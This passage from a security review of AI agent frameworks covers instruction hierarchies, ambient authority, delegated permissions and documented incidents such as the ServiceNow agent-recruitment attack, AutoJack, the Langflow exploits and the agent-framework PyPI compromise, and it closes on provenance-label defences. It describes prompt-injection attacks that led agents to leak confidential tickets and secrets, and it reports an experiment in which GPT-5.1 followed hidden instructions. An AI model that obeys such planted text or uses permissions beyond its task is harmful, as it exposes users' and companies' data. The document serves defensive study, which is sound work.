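The effect of prompt placement also varies among commercial models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) moved an identical block of rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance rose by 6.6 percentage points in Claude Haiku and fell by 8.7 in Gemini Flash, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. Following instructions more closely can also reduce task success. In *SCOPE* (2025), an agent made fewer errors when its guidelines were in the user prompt, but it solved 41% of its tasks, compared with 46% when they were in the system prompt. The paper attributes this to the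 agent following the user-prompt guidelines too strictly and giving up early.

This may be partly because models identify roles poorly. Ye and colleagues used their probes to measure how strongly a model registered text as part of the system prompt, and found that the text's position had more effect than its role marker. The signal was strongest at the very beginning and faded quickly. But the Qwen models favored later instructions, so a strong signal doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the text.

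The instruction hierarchy therefore specifies which text should take priority in a conflict, but it doesn't reliably predict which text the model will follow. He et al. partly acknowledge this when they note that texts within their system-effective level don't all have the same privilege, and that position can matter. Their definition still identifies a real error, because a harness that presents a supplier's words as the user's misinforms the model, whatever the model then does. But text isn't necessarily most dangerous where its label is highest. In the August tests, the user's label was enough to reach every objective. The system level clearly added persistence, since a planted subagent's instructions remain in force for later requests unrelated to the original file.

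## Whose permissions does an agent use, and how can an attacker borrow them?

Even an attacker who fully controls the model through injected text can do only what the agent's process and credentials allow, but these often allow a great deal. Developers seldom know in advance which files and services a task will need, so they tend to give an agent access to everything it might need and leave the credentials where all of its tools can use them.

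Security researchers call this ambient authority. A program has it because of where it runs, even if no one granted it for the specific action. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) lists the usual sources for agents in the cloud, including keys stored in the environment, access to internal networks, and the ability to run commands and change shared data. If the agent's environment contains the key to a payroll system, a command meant only to count the words in a report can also use that key, and so can anyone who alters the command.

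### One file request under three arrangements

Suppose the supplier has hidden a passage in the report that leads the office worker's agent to request a list of salaries from the company's file server. Whether the server returns the list depends on whose permissions come with the request.

The agent may act with the office worker's own rights, as most programs on a personal computer do. The server then checks whether the worker can read the salary list, and refuses if the worker is in sales. If the worker is in payroll, the server sends the file, because it can't distinguish a request the worker wanted from one the supplier caused. An agent in the cloud can work the same way with an on-behalf-of token, a credential that lets it act for one user with no more rights than that user has.

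Many companies instead give the agent a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If the whole staff shares the agent, this account needs access to whatever any of them might ask for, so the server sends the salary list even when the office worker is in sales. Goel points out that even without an attacker, employees can get source code they have no permission to open by asking such an agent for it. Such access is also hard to investigate afterwards, because the logs record only the last credential in the chain, not the user, agent or task behind it (Layani, 2026, *Breaking the Paperclip*).

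Google's Dialogflow CX, a platform for building customer-service chatbots, has had more than one security flaw involving service accounts. Tenable, a security company, found that some Dialogflow CX tools ran under a Google account with broad permissions, so a user who could edit a tool could start other cloud programs without permission to do so. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes a similar flaw in webhooks, the connections through which a chatbot calls outside services. Until Google fixed it in February 2025, a user with rights over one chatbot could gain rights over resources across a whole project.

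In the narrowest arrangement, the agent gets rights for a single task. When the office worker asks for a summary, the agent gets permission to read that report within the next hour and to send one email to the worker's own address. The server refuses to send the salary list even if the worker is in payroll, because the task doesn't include it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what such a right should specify: the resource, the permitted operation, any limits on values, an expiry time, whether the agent may pass the right on, and which steps need approval.

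Somebody has to work out these rights before the agent starts. This is easy for a summary but hard for a task like "find out why this supplier is always late," which could involve contracts, invoices and several people's email. If the rights are too narrow, the agent gets stuck or keeps asking for more, and if they are too broad, it has ambient authority again. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that limiting which resources an agent can reach is more practical than limiting everything it might do. Even if the rights were perfect, the hidden passage could still distort the summary.

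The agent doesn't have to hold the credentials. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a separate custodian checks the approval and carries out that operation. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore can't steal credentials from it.

### Rights that pass between agents

Delegation can undo a careful grant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authority drift: by the time a request reaches a tool, the permission behind it has become broader, harder to trace or longer-lasting than the one the user gave. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a simple rule to prevent it. If $A_i$ is the set of actions open to the $i$-th person or agent in a chain of $n$, the last agent may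 perform only the actions in

$$A_{\text{eff}} = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

If a framework intersects permissions along a chain of delegation, the last agent can perform only the actions that everyone in the chain could have performed. Suppose an office worker can read the salary list but gives the main agent access only to a supplier's folder, and the main agent gives a subagent access only to chapter 3 of a document in that folder. The subagent can then read only that chapter. An agent can't gain rights by asking a more powerful agent for help, because adding an agent to the chain never enlarges the set of permitted actions.

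Under this rule, an injection can still misuse any action left in the set, so the paper's claim that the rule prevents the confused deputy problem by design is too strong. Applied strictly, the rule would also have stopped Hardy's compiler from doing the legitimate work of writing usage statistics while running on a user's behalf, because its users had no permission to write them.

Hardy concluded that the system needed capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a resource and permit its use. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* explains that the operators would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would have supplied one for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have named it as the output file.

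Permissions also need to end on time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that checking permissions only at the start of a long task is not enough, because somebody may withdraw a permission while the agents are working. Subagents can also keep running after someone shuts down the agent supervising them.

### What an audit of a local agent found

OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own computers, where it can run commands, read files, control the browser, send messages and use stored passwords. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, Nanobot and PicoClaw as programs that run with the full rights of the user who starts them. A developer using a framework such as LangChain decides what rights the finished program has, but these agents are complete products with that decision already made.

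Every component of such an agent has the agent's full permissions. The code that saves memories can access the user's passwords as easily as the code that runs commands can, so no internal boundary limits the damage from a mistake. A flaw in one component can also undo the protection another provides. For example, a permission check is useless if the agent runs it after the action it was supposed to prevent.

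The researchers audited only OpenClaw. They collected all 602 security advisories published for it between 31 January and 15 May 2026 and kept the 446 for which they could recover the vulnerable code. Of these, 12 were critical and 134 high in severity. The largest class, with 77 advisories, was authorisation bypass, in which an attacker gets past a permission check. This class and four closely related ones, such as missing authorisation and missing authentication, account for 136 advisories, or 30%. Path traversal and command injection were the next largest classes, with about 30 each.

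Zhang and colleagues then tested whether automatic code scanners could find these flaws. They wrote 47 new rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL, using only advisories published before April, and tested both scanners on the 217 later advisories. With their standard rules, Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later flaws and CodeQL 13.8%. The new rules raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%. The researchers explain that the standard rules cover mistakes common on websites, while agents also build prompts, load skills and fetch addresses supplied by a model.

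The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks. The researchers counted a flaw as detected if a scanner raised any warning in a file that the fix later changed, so rules that raise many warnings will match some flaws by chance. The two scanners with the new rules produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings on OpenClaw's code from June. The researchers checked 25 from each, and only three in each sample were correct. Incomplete blocklists were among the hardest flaws to find, because a list with a missing entry looks like a complete one.

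The audit is good evidence that permission checks have been a weak point in OpenClaw. It is weaker evidence about other local agents, which may divide their work differently. The advisories also cover only reported flaws.

### Privileged environments in the cloud

Goel's May 2026 analysis covers agents that companies host in the cloud, and it assumes that the cloud infrastructure has no bugs. Even then, an agent can get more authority than its own environment provides. It may run in a sandbox with few permissions but be able to start the company's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases software. The pipeline often has the credentials for the live product, so an agent that can write the pipeline's scripts can in effect use those credentials.

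Goel also ran a small experiment with GPT-5.1 and five tools, testing each of four problems ten times without a defence and ten times with one.

| What the agent did wrong | Defence | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the command line when it only needed to read and write files | Offer only the necessary tools | 40% | 0% |
| Followed instructions hidden in a project's files | Filter the content | 90% | 50% |
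| Exposed secrets stored in its environment | Remove the secrets | 100% | 0% |
| Ran a pipeline script that sent secrets out | Check the script against a policy | 100% | 0% |

Ten clean runs can't show that a rate is zero, since an agent that misbehaved a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of producing them. But the result for removing secrets from the environment doesn't depend on the sample size, because an agent can't leak a key that isn't there. Removing the secrets didn't reduce the agent's success at its task and added only 23 seconds of running time, compared with 54 minutes for the content filter. Newer models would probably follow fewer hidden instructions than GPT-5.1 did, but any command they ran would still have access to any secrets left in the environment.

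### Control planes that trust local requests

A control plane is the interface people use to configure, start and manage agents. Anyone with access to it can usually decide what an agent runs, so it needs strong protection. It is often poorly protected when it runs on a developer's own computer, because developers assume that any request from that machine comes from the person using it.

A browsing agent breaks this assumption because it runs on the developer's machine but loads pages written by strangers. Microsoft found an example in AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface for its multi-agent framework AutoGen, and called the attack AutoJack. A development version of AutoGen Studio included a local service that started tool programs on request. According to Microsoft, the service had three weaknesses. It accepted connections that appeared to come from the same machine. The login check skipped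 the service because the designers expected it to do its own checking, but it never did. It also started any program named in the request. If an agent on that machine opened a hostile page, a script on the page could contact the service and run commands under the developer's account.

For this attack to work, the model only had to open the page, perhaps to summarize it for the user. It didn't need to follow a hostile instruction. One step in Microsoft's explanation is puzzling, because a browser normally reports the address of the page that opens a connection, and the service should have rejected an outside address. But Microsoft demonstrated the attack from start to finish.

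The maintainers changed the service so that it no longer takes the program's name from the connection request and now requires the normal login check. The flawed service was never in a release on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, so only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its GitHub code before the fix could have been exposed.

Layani, of the security company Oasis, describes similar flaws in Paperclip, an open-source control plane that people were already using. It manages what its developers call "zero-human companies", groups of agents that run a business. In local mode, Paperclip treated every request from the same machine as the administrator's, and a hostile web page in the developer's browser could make its requests look local. On servers, several routes had no access check and revealed internal data to strangers.

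The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-41679, has the maximum severity score of 10. Anyone could open a Paperclip account without confirming an email address and then approve their own request for a powerful API key. Paperclip let only administrators create a company, but its permission check on imports was less strict and let anyone with that key import one, which had the same effect. An imported company could contain an agent set up to run a command, so a stranger could run code on the server.

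Version 2026.416.0 requires administrator rights to import a new company. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that version 0.3.1 fixed the local flaw. It also mentions a Langflow flaw that attackers exploited within 20 hours. Layani told SC Media that agent platforms often connect to credentials and sensitive information, so a captured control plane can expose far more than the platform itself.

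### A shared environment at Google

Dialogflow CX lets developers add Python code to a chatbot's conversations. All the chatbots in a Google Cloud project that used this feature ran their code in one shared environment, which Google managed. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes how code from one chatbot could replace the program that ran the code for all of them. An attacker could then read users' conversations and send replies that appeared to come from the chatbot, for example to ask for a password. The Google Cloud customer's logs didn't record the replacement.

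The attack required permission to edit one chatbot, so the most likely attackers were insiders and people who had taken over a developer's account. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attack didn't involve the language model. Varonis writes that an attacker could control every agent in the project, but its description of the shared environment covers only agents that used the code feature. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the attacker could interfere with other chatbots "in some cases."

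Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed it in June, and Varonis knows of no attacks before then. The chatbots' code shared one environment, which probably saved effort, but Google's permission system still treated the chatbots as separate.

### Credentials inside an AWS sandbox

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore is a service for building and running agents. Its Python toolkit has a function that installs packages in the sandbox where an agent runs code. The function put the package's name into a command, so a specially written name could add other commands. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) attributes the first version of the flaw to an incomplete blocklist. AWS replaced the blocklist with an allowlist in April 2026, but Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust found that the new check still accepted almost any text in one part of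 the name.

The July fix, version 1.18.1, tightened the allowlist again and made the command line treat the whole name as plain text. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, describes this as the fix that helped. Treating the name as plain text follows the same principle as passing the city as data in the hotel search.

The consequences depended on what the customer's sandbox could access. According to Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore*, the default sandbox has no AWS credentials, but customers can create their own sandboxes and attach a role, which is a set of permissions for other AWS services. If a customer had attached a role, Smith reports, Garcia's commands could retrieve its temporary credentials from inside the sandbox. The severity score is 7.3 whether or not a role was attached. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises customers who can't upgrade not to pass untrusted or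 model-generated package names to the function.

### ServiceNow's agents recruit each other

An agent with few abilities can also ask a more powerful agent to act for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that this works when the more powerful agent accepts the request as legitimate, which models are especially likely to do because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

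Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, demonstrated this in Now Assist, the agent system of the business software company ServiceNow. Costello used an account that could create support tickets but couldn't read other people's, and wrote a ticket with hidden instructions. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent called on a second agent that could change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, which the account could read. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

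The agents ran with the administrator's rights because, by default, Now Assist uses the rights of the person who starts the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text the agents read. Three other defaults let one agent recruit others: the available models supported recruitment, agents deployed in the same place automatically joined the same team, and each new agent was visible to the rest of its team. The attack also needed tools that could act without approval.

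Giving each agent its own permissions could have stopped this. The categorising agent didn't need to change records, so it wouldn't have had permission to, and under the intersection rule it couldn't have gained that permission by calling another agent. In Now Assist, the agent was limited only by its tools, and it could get access to more of them by calling another agent.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that this was intended behaviour and clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that it was not a bug in the AI, according to The Hacker News (2025), but called it alarming for that very reason, because the settings are easy to overlook. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for powerful tools and separating agents into teams by task. (It also sells a product that monitors for such attacks.)

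### Flaw or risky configuration?

One way to tell a framework flaw from a risky configuration is to ask whether a customer who had used every available protection would still have been vulnerable. AutoJack was a framework flaw, because switching on AutoGen Studio's login did not protect the exposed service. The Dialogflow case was also a framework flaw, because customers could not see or change the shared environment. Costello's ServiceNow attack relied on a risky configuration, because customers could have prevented it with settings they already had.

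The Paperclip and AgentCore cases each combined a flaw in the software with a setting that its users controlled. Paperclip's weaker check on imports was a flaw in the code, but strangers could reach it because of open registration, a default setting that operators could review. In AgentCore, AWS mishandled a package name, and the customer's choice of role determined how much damage that mistake could do.

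The test is less fair when the risky setting is the default. ServiceNow grouped customers' agents into one team by default, and AppOmni says many administrators didn't realise this. A vendor can fix a default for every customer, while a clearer manual helps only those who read it and act on it. ServiceNow had a reason to keep the default, because agents that can find each other complete more tasks, but it could have limited automatic recruitment to read-only agents.

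Vendors also don't distinguish consistently between vulnerabilities and risky configurations. Google treated the overly broad rights behind Dialogflow's webhooks as a vulnerability and fixed them on its own servers. But when Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that the default permissions of agents on Google's Vertex AI platform could expose a customer's private data and some of Google's own source code, Google revised its documentation. A vulnerability normally gets a CVE and a fix, and security tools can then warn customers who haven't installed the fix. A risky configuration usually gets neither, so each customer has to discover it alone, and counts of published vulnerabilities leave it out.

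## How common are these flaws, and have attackers used them?

Nobody knows what share of agent frameworks contain flaws like these. Researchers can count reported flaws or audit particular agents to find more, but both results depend on where people have looked. Measuring how often attackers use the flaws takes a different kind of evidence.

### What the advisory counts show

Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub's database of security advisories for language-model terms and product names and found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. About two-thirds were rated high or critical in severity. About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

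The researchers found familiar coding mistakes and no new class specific to language models. Code injection appeared in 24 advisories, and unsafe deserialisation, the kind of mistake behind LangGrinch, in 22. Command injection may be the most common, since its two entries in the CWE catalogue appeared 22 and 19 times.

That result is weaker than it sounds. People label advisories from a fixed catalogue, so a new kind of mistake would first appear under an existing label. The catalogue does have an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, but it isn't among the ten most common labels.

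To see what the labels leave out, the researchers randomly sampled 100 advisories about packages with some connection to language models. They classified each by hand using a list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Supply-chain risk, which here includes weaknesses in the components that other software depends on, applied to 44. Excessive agency, where a model has more power than it should, applied to 20, and prompt injection to 18. More than one risk applied to 37 advisories.

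Of the 18 advisories with prompt injection, 13 also involved excessive agency or careless handling of the model's output, and seven involved both. In those seven, an attacker's text can influence the model, the framework passes on the output without checking it, and a tool with too much power acts on it. The official label describes only the coding mistake, not the model's part in the attack.

"Old bugs in new software" therefore describes the mistakes fairly, but not how attackers reach them. For example, a reviewer who checked only what users type would have missed the flaw in Semantic Kernel's hotel search, where the hostile value came from the model.

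Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, studied an older set of 529 CVEs in 77 projects and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They classed 98 of the CVEs (18.5%) as specific to language models. But they sorted flaws by what the software mishandled, such as a model file, a prompt template or the model's output. A flaw that lets a program run hostile code when it opens a model file is a language-model flaw under their scheme but a plain deserialisation flaw in the CWE catalogue. The two studies mostly describe the same flaws in different terms.

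Only 41 of the 529 CVEs were in agent frameworks, across 12 projects. That is 3.4 per project, compared with 10 for applications and user interfaces. The count partly reflects what people had a reason to examine, since 348 of the CVEs came from huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws, so the lower rate doesn't show that agent frameworks were safer. Attention has since moved to agents. Zhang and colleagues collected 602 OpenClaw advisories covering less than four months of 2026, about twice as many as Shifat and colleagues found across GitHub for a whole year.

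Wang and colleagues also estimated that 45.6% of 63,243 language-model services on the public internet had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three products, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for over 90% of the vulnerable services. This is good evidence that many operators of those products are slow to update, but much weaker evidence about agents built with a library such as LangChain, because it is hard to identify an agent's library by scanning from outside.

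### Suspected flaws and triggered flaws

Advisory counts include only reported flaws. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an automated auditing system of that name to look for unreported flaws in five popular open-source coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. AgentLens first reads an agent's code to find suspicious points and the protections around them, then runs the agent in a test environment to see whether an attack works. It confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which have CVEs so far, and took about 40 minutes per agent.

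AgentLens marked 535 suspicious points in the five agents and narrowed them down to 70 possible attacks, 44 of which worked. The number of suspicious points in an agent was a poor guide to its number of confirmed vulnerabilities. Goose had 303 suspicious points and 12 confirmed vulnerabilities, while Aider had 60 and 8.

A suspicious line of code is a vulnerability only if hostile input can reach it. In ordinary software, an analyst can often check this by tracing the code. In an agent, it also depends on whether the model calls a tool and with what arguments, and the call may come only partway through a longer task. Even then, a permission check may stop the attack before it does harm. A static scanner, which reads code without running it, therefore reports many flaws that nobody can trigger. A tool that runs the agent can miss real flaws because it confirms only those its tests reach.

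Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with one earlier tool of each type. Agent Audit reads the code, and AgentFuzz sends test messages to the running agent. The table shows how many vulnerabilities the researchers could confirm.

| Agent | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Agent Audit wrongly flagged dummy keys in Langflow's test files as leaked credentials. AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single message can trigger, so it can miss those that depend on several steps. In Aider, AgentFuzz found 171 code paths to dangerous operations, but none of its 30 test messages reached any of those operations. Agent Audit did worse than AgentFuzz on Langflow and better on Aider, so this small comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

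The comparison favours AgentLens, but Lv and colleagues ran all three tools and judged the findings themselves, and the numbers are too small for exact ratios to mean much. They also could not tell how many flaws AgentLens missed in the five agents. It found 15 of the 20 known OpenClaw flaws in a separate set, so the five agents probably have more than 44 flaws.

However, a confirmed flaw isn't necessarily serious. One of Aider's CVEs concerns its web reader, which didn't check whether an address belonged to a cloud provider's internal services. In the test, a README file supplied such an address, but the user told Aider to fetch it, and Aider asked the user to confirm. An attacker would therefore need the user's cooperation to exploit the flaw.

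The 12 public CVEs also support the argument that official labels leave out the model's role. The catalogue classes six of them as code injection, but in five of those six the attacker supplies only text for the model to read, such as a README file, a comment, a coding standard or a tool's reply. Anyone searching the catalogue by flaw type for prompt injection would miss all five. One of them, CVE-2026-10175 in Aider, is close to the relabelling that He and colleagues studied, because instructions from a README can pass from the model that plans a change to the model that edits the files.

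### Gaps in the samples

All of these studies over-represent popular open-source projects. Wang and colleagues included only projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks that users give to projects they like), and each of the five agents in the AgentLens study had more than 24,000. This could bias the results in either direction. Popular projects may have more reported flaws because more people look for them, but they also have more people to fix them. An obscure framework with no advisories may be well written, or nobody may have examined it.

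GitHub's database covers open-source packages, so closed products hardly appear in it. For example, it wouldn't include the problems that researchers found in ServiceNow's agents or Google's Dialogflow. The agents that companies build for their own staff are even less visible, because outsiders usually can't inspect them.

The advisories are mostly about flaws in code, whereas academic research has focused on attacks on the model's input. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with input attacks such as prompt injection and jailbreaking. Only four (4.7%) dealt with the action layer, which covers tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes.

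The review ends in December 2025, so it doesn't cover the many 2026 studies of scaffolding, and it may have missed some papers from the year before that cutoff. But it may help explain why security companies, rather than universities, found so many of the framework flaws.

### Langflow, which attackers have exploited repeatedly

The main official record of flaws that attackers have used is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA adds a flaw only when there is evidence of real attacks, so a researcher's test showing that an attack is possible is not enough. Langflow, IBM's open-source tool for building agents out of visual blocks, appears in the catalogue repeatedly.

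The series began with CVE-2025-3248, which has a severity score of 9.8. Langflow's code-checking service accepted requests without a login, and a specially written request could run code on the server. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) dates the flaw's publication to 7 April 2025 and CISA's listing to 5 May. Langflow 1.3.0 fixed the flaw by requiring a login.

That remedy wasn't available for CVE-2026-33017, because the flawed service has to work without a login so that visitors can run agents that their owners have made public. According to Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, the service wrongly accepted a visitor's definition of the agent, which could include code. Langflow runs what its users build, so any service that lets a stranger submit part of an agent can lead to RCE. CISA gave federal agencies until 8 April 2026 to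 fix CVE-2026-33017.

CISA listed three more Langflow flaws over the next few months. It added CVE-2025-34291 on 21 May 2026, The Hacker News reported. Langflow didn't properly check where a request had come from, so an attacker could take full control of the system. CVE-2026-55255 followed in early July, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026).

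The last of the three, CVE-2026-9198, followed in August. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) explains that it let attackers without an account run code by combining several of Langflow's functions. By 27 August the catalogue contained six Langflow flaws, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026).

A CISA listing doesn't show how many victims there were. CrowdSec, a security company that monitors attack traffic, gives a rare idea of the scale of attempts to exploit CVE-2026-33497, a flaw that CISA had not listed. The flaw let strangers read files on a Langflow server, including the key that signs login tokens. Between 19 and 31 August 2026, CrowdSec saw 275 internet addresses send requests that matched the attack. These requests show that people tried the attack, but not that they succeeded, since Langflow had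 fixed the flaw in version 1.7.1.

Attacks continued into the autumn. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported on 1 September that attackers were using CVE-2026-0768, which also lets anyone run Python code on the server without a login. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) linked the September attacks to a search for credentials. In mid-October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) again reported attempts to exploit a critical Langflow flaw.

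Meanwhile, IBM kept finding and fixing other flaws, disclosing three on 24 August and four on 28 October. Two of these seven are closer to the attacks on templates and model output. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) describes CVE-2026-19295, a flaw in how Langflow evaluates templates for agent workflows. A logged-in user could bypass the setting that disables custom components and run commands on the server. Cornelißen's *Langflow* (2026) describes CVE-2026-110193, which let a user with few rights get Langflow's built-in AI assistant to write and submit a component containing such commands. Both sources describe IBM's own disclosures rather than attacks.

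Old flaws also remain useful to attackers. Social media posts that Intruder collected in November 2026 describe someone using CVE-2025-3248, which had been public for 19 months, against a decoy server to look for AI provider keys. Microsoft had linked the attacker's IP address to a campaign that used AI agents.

In every exploited flaw whose published description gives a cause, the attacker didn't need to influence a model. Langflow's server is a control plane that accepted requests it should have refused. The record of attacks is strong evidence that attackers look for exposed agent platforms and want the credentials stored on them. It is weaker evidence about frameworks such as LangChain, which are libraries inside other programs and may not give outsiders anything to connect to.

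### The compromise of Microsoft Agent Framework

Attackers can also tamper with the framework itself before developers install it. This happened on 17 November 2026 to Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building and coordinating agents. Microsoft confirmed in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026) that somebody had published two unauthorised versions of its `agent-framework` package on PyPI. Both contained code that steals credentials.

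The code ran every time Python started on a machine with either version installed, even if no program there used the framework. It didn't require prompt injection, a flaw in the framework, or an agent. It collected passwords and keys from the machine and requested new access tokens from cloud services. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes automated build pipelines as the worst affected, because any pipeline that did a fresh install while the malicious versions were available ran the code with all of its own permissions.

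Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 at 21:08, and both were gone by about 21:30, according to Read (2026) in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis for the security company Wiz. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* says the company detected each version within three minutes. Detecting 1.26.1 quickly didn't end the attack, because the attacker could still publish and replaced it with 1.26.2, according to SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026).

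SafeDep puts the package's downloads at about 192,000 a month. At a steady rate, that would be roughly 240 downloads in 55 minutes, though some would have been for older versions. Successful thefts were probably fewer. Read and colleagues at Wiz found that the attackers collected the stolen data through a free public web service that captured at most 50 requests, and one machine could have sent several. Still, a single request could contain working credentials for a company's cloud systems.

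Investigators haven't confirmed how the attacker got in. Microsoft's public source code didn't contain the malicious code, which suggests the attacker built the packages elsewhere and uploaded them directly. SafeDep noticed that an account created on the day of the attack had permission to publish `agent-framework` and five related packages. PyPI doesn't reveal who uploaded a file, so this is strong circumstantial evidence but not proof.

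The account still had that permission the next day. Four of the five related packages install automatically with `agent-framework`, and version 1.26.0, the last clean one, accepts newer releases of all four. If the account had published a malicious release of any of them, a developer who followed Microsoft's advice to stay on 1.26.0 could have received it. Microsoft's alternative, fixing the exact version of each component, avoids this risk. Taylor reported on 25 November that the attack had not affected any other Agent Framework package.

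Developers had no reliable way to recognise the malicious versions. PyPI can store a signed statement of where a package came from, but SafeDep found none for version 1.26.0 either, so the lack of one on the malicious versions wasn't a warning sign. Chat templates in downloaded model files similarly lack provenance.

Microsoft closed the framework's GitHub repository as a precaution. On 1 December, Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported that the company had given no date for reopening it. The attack was the second of its kind on a Microsoft package in six months. In May, somebody used a stolen token to publish fake versions of the durabletask package. Neither SafeDep nor Wiz found a link between the two attacks.

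### Template injection and relabelled instructions in real attacks

None of these attacks is known to have used template injection in a prompt or to have relabelled outside text as a message from the user. Two other incidents more closely resemble these techniques.

404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware. According to researchers, the malware would steal people's credentials when they opened it in a harness such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. The attackers were clearly targeting people who use coding agents, but opening malware in such a tool can run code without the model following any instruction.

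The other incident appears in a one-line summary on a news aggregator, Feedbagel's *Microsoft open source packages compromised with credential-stealing malware targeting AI coding agents*. According to the summary, a prompt injection in the title of a GitHub issue, a public report of a problem in a project, compromised about 4,000 developers' machines. If this is accurate, prompt injection has already had thousands of victims. It is unclear from the summary whether the scaffolding also relabelled the title, for example by inserting it into a prompt template under the user's role.

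The lack of confirmed cases could mean that attackers rarely use these methods, or that nobody recognises the attacks when they happen. Suppose each attack has a probability $d$ of leading to a public report that correctly names the method. If the attacks are independent, the chance of hearing nothing after $n$ of them is

$$(1-d)^n$$

If $d$ is 20%, 50 attacks would almost certainly produce at least one report. If $d$ is 1%, there is a 60% chance that they would produce none. Nobody has measured $d$, but it is probably higher for template injection than for relabelled instructions.

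An attacker who uses template injection against a server has to submit unusual template expressions, which defenders can look for in the server's logs, much as CrowdSec recognised attacks on Langflow. The best-known flaws also have CVEs, so CISA can list them if it learns of attacks. The lack of reported attacks is therefore some evidence that template injection against agent servers is uncommon. It is weaker evidence that attacks through chat templates in model files are uncommon, because those templates run on people's own machines and Hugging Face's scanners failed to flag the ones Fogel and colleagues tested.

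Relabelled instructions are much harder to notice, because a deceived subagent uses permissions it really has. An investigator who later finds a leaked file may blame a stolen password or a careless employee. CISA's catalogue helps little, because it lists only flaws with a CVE, and much relabelling is intended behaviour. He et al. published their experiments only in August 2026, so few investigators would have known what to look for before then. The lack of reports is therefore very weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

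Attackers may also have had little need for relabelling so far. Someone who finds an unpatched Langflow server can run code on it through web requests, without involving a model that could refuse. An attack through relabelled text works only if an agent reads the right file and passes the text on.

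## Which designs keep outside text from gaining authority?

Outside text gains authority when the scaffolding fails to track its origin. Filters that search for suspicious wording can miss instructions that look ordinary, such as a supplier's request to quote amounts in euros. Several research groups have therefore designed scaffolding that records each text's origin and uses it to limit what the text can influence. These checks ignore wording, so persuasive language does not help a text pass them.

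### Provenance labels and the low-water-mark rule

A provenance label records how far to trust a text's source. The scaffolding stores the label separately from the text, so writing on a web page cannot change it. Ordinary code checks the label before each important action, so the check does not depend on the model identifying the source correctly.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) takes the rule for combining labels from an integrity model that Biba published in 1977. In the low-water-mark version, a program that reads untrusted data drops to that data's trust level, and a program can't change anything at a higher level than its own. An agent under this rule can't authorise a payment after its language model has read an untrusted web page.

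The rule also covers the text a model writes. If the model derives text $z$ from sources $x$ and $y$, then

$$\ell(z) = \min(\ell(x), \ell(y))$$

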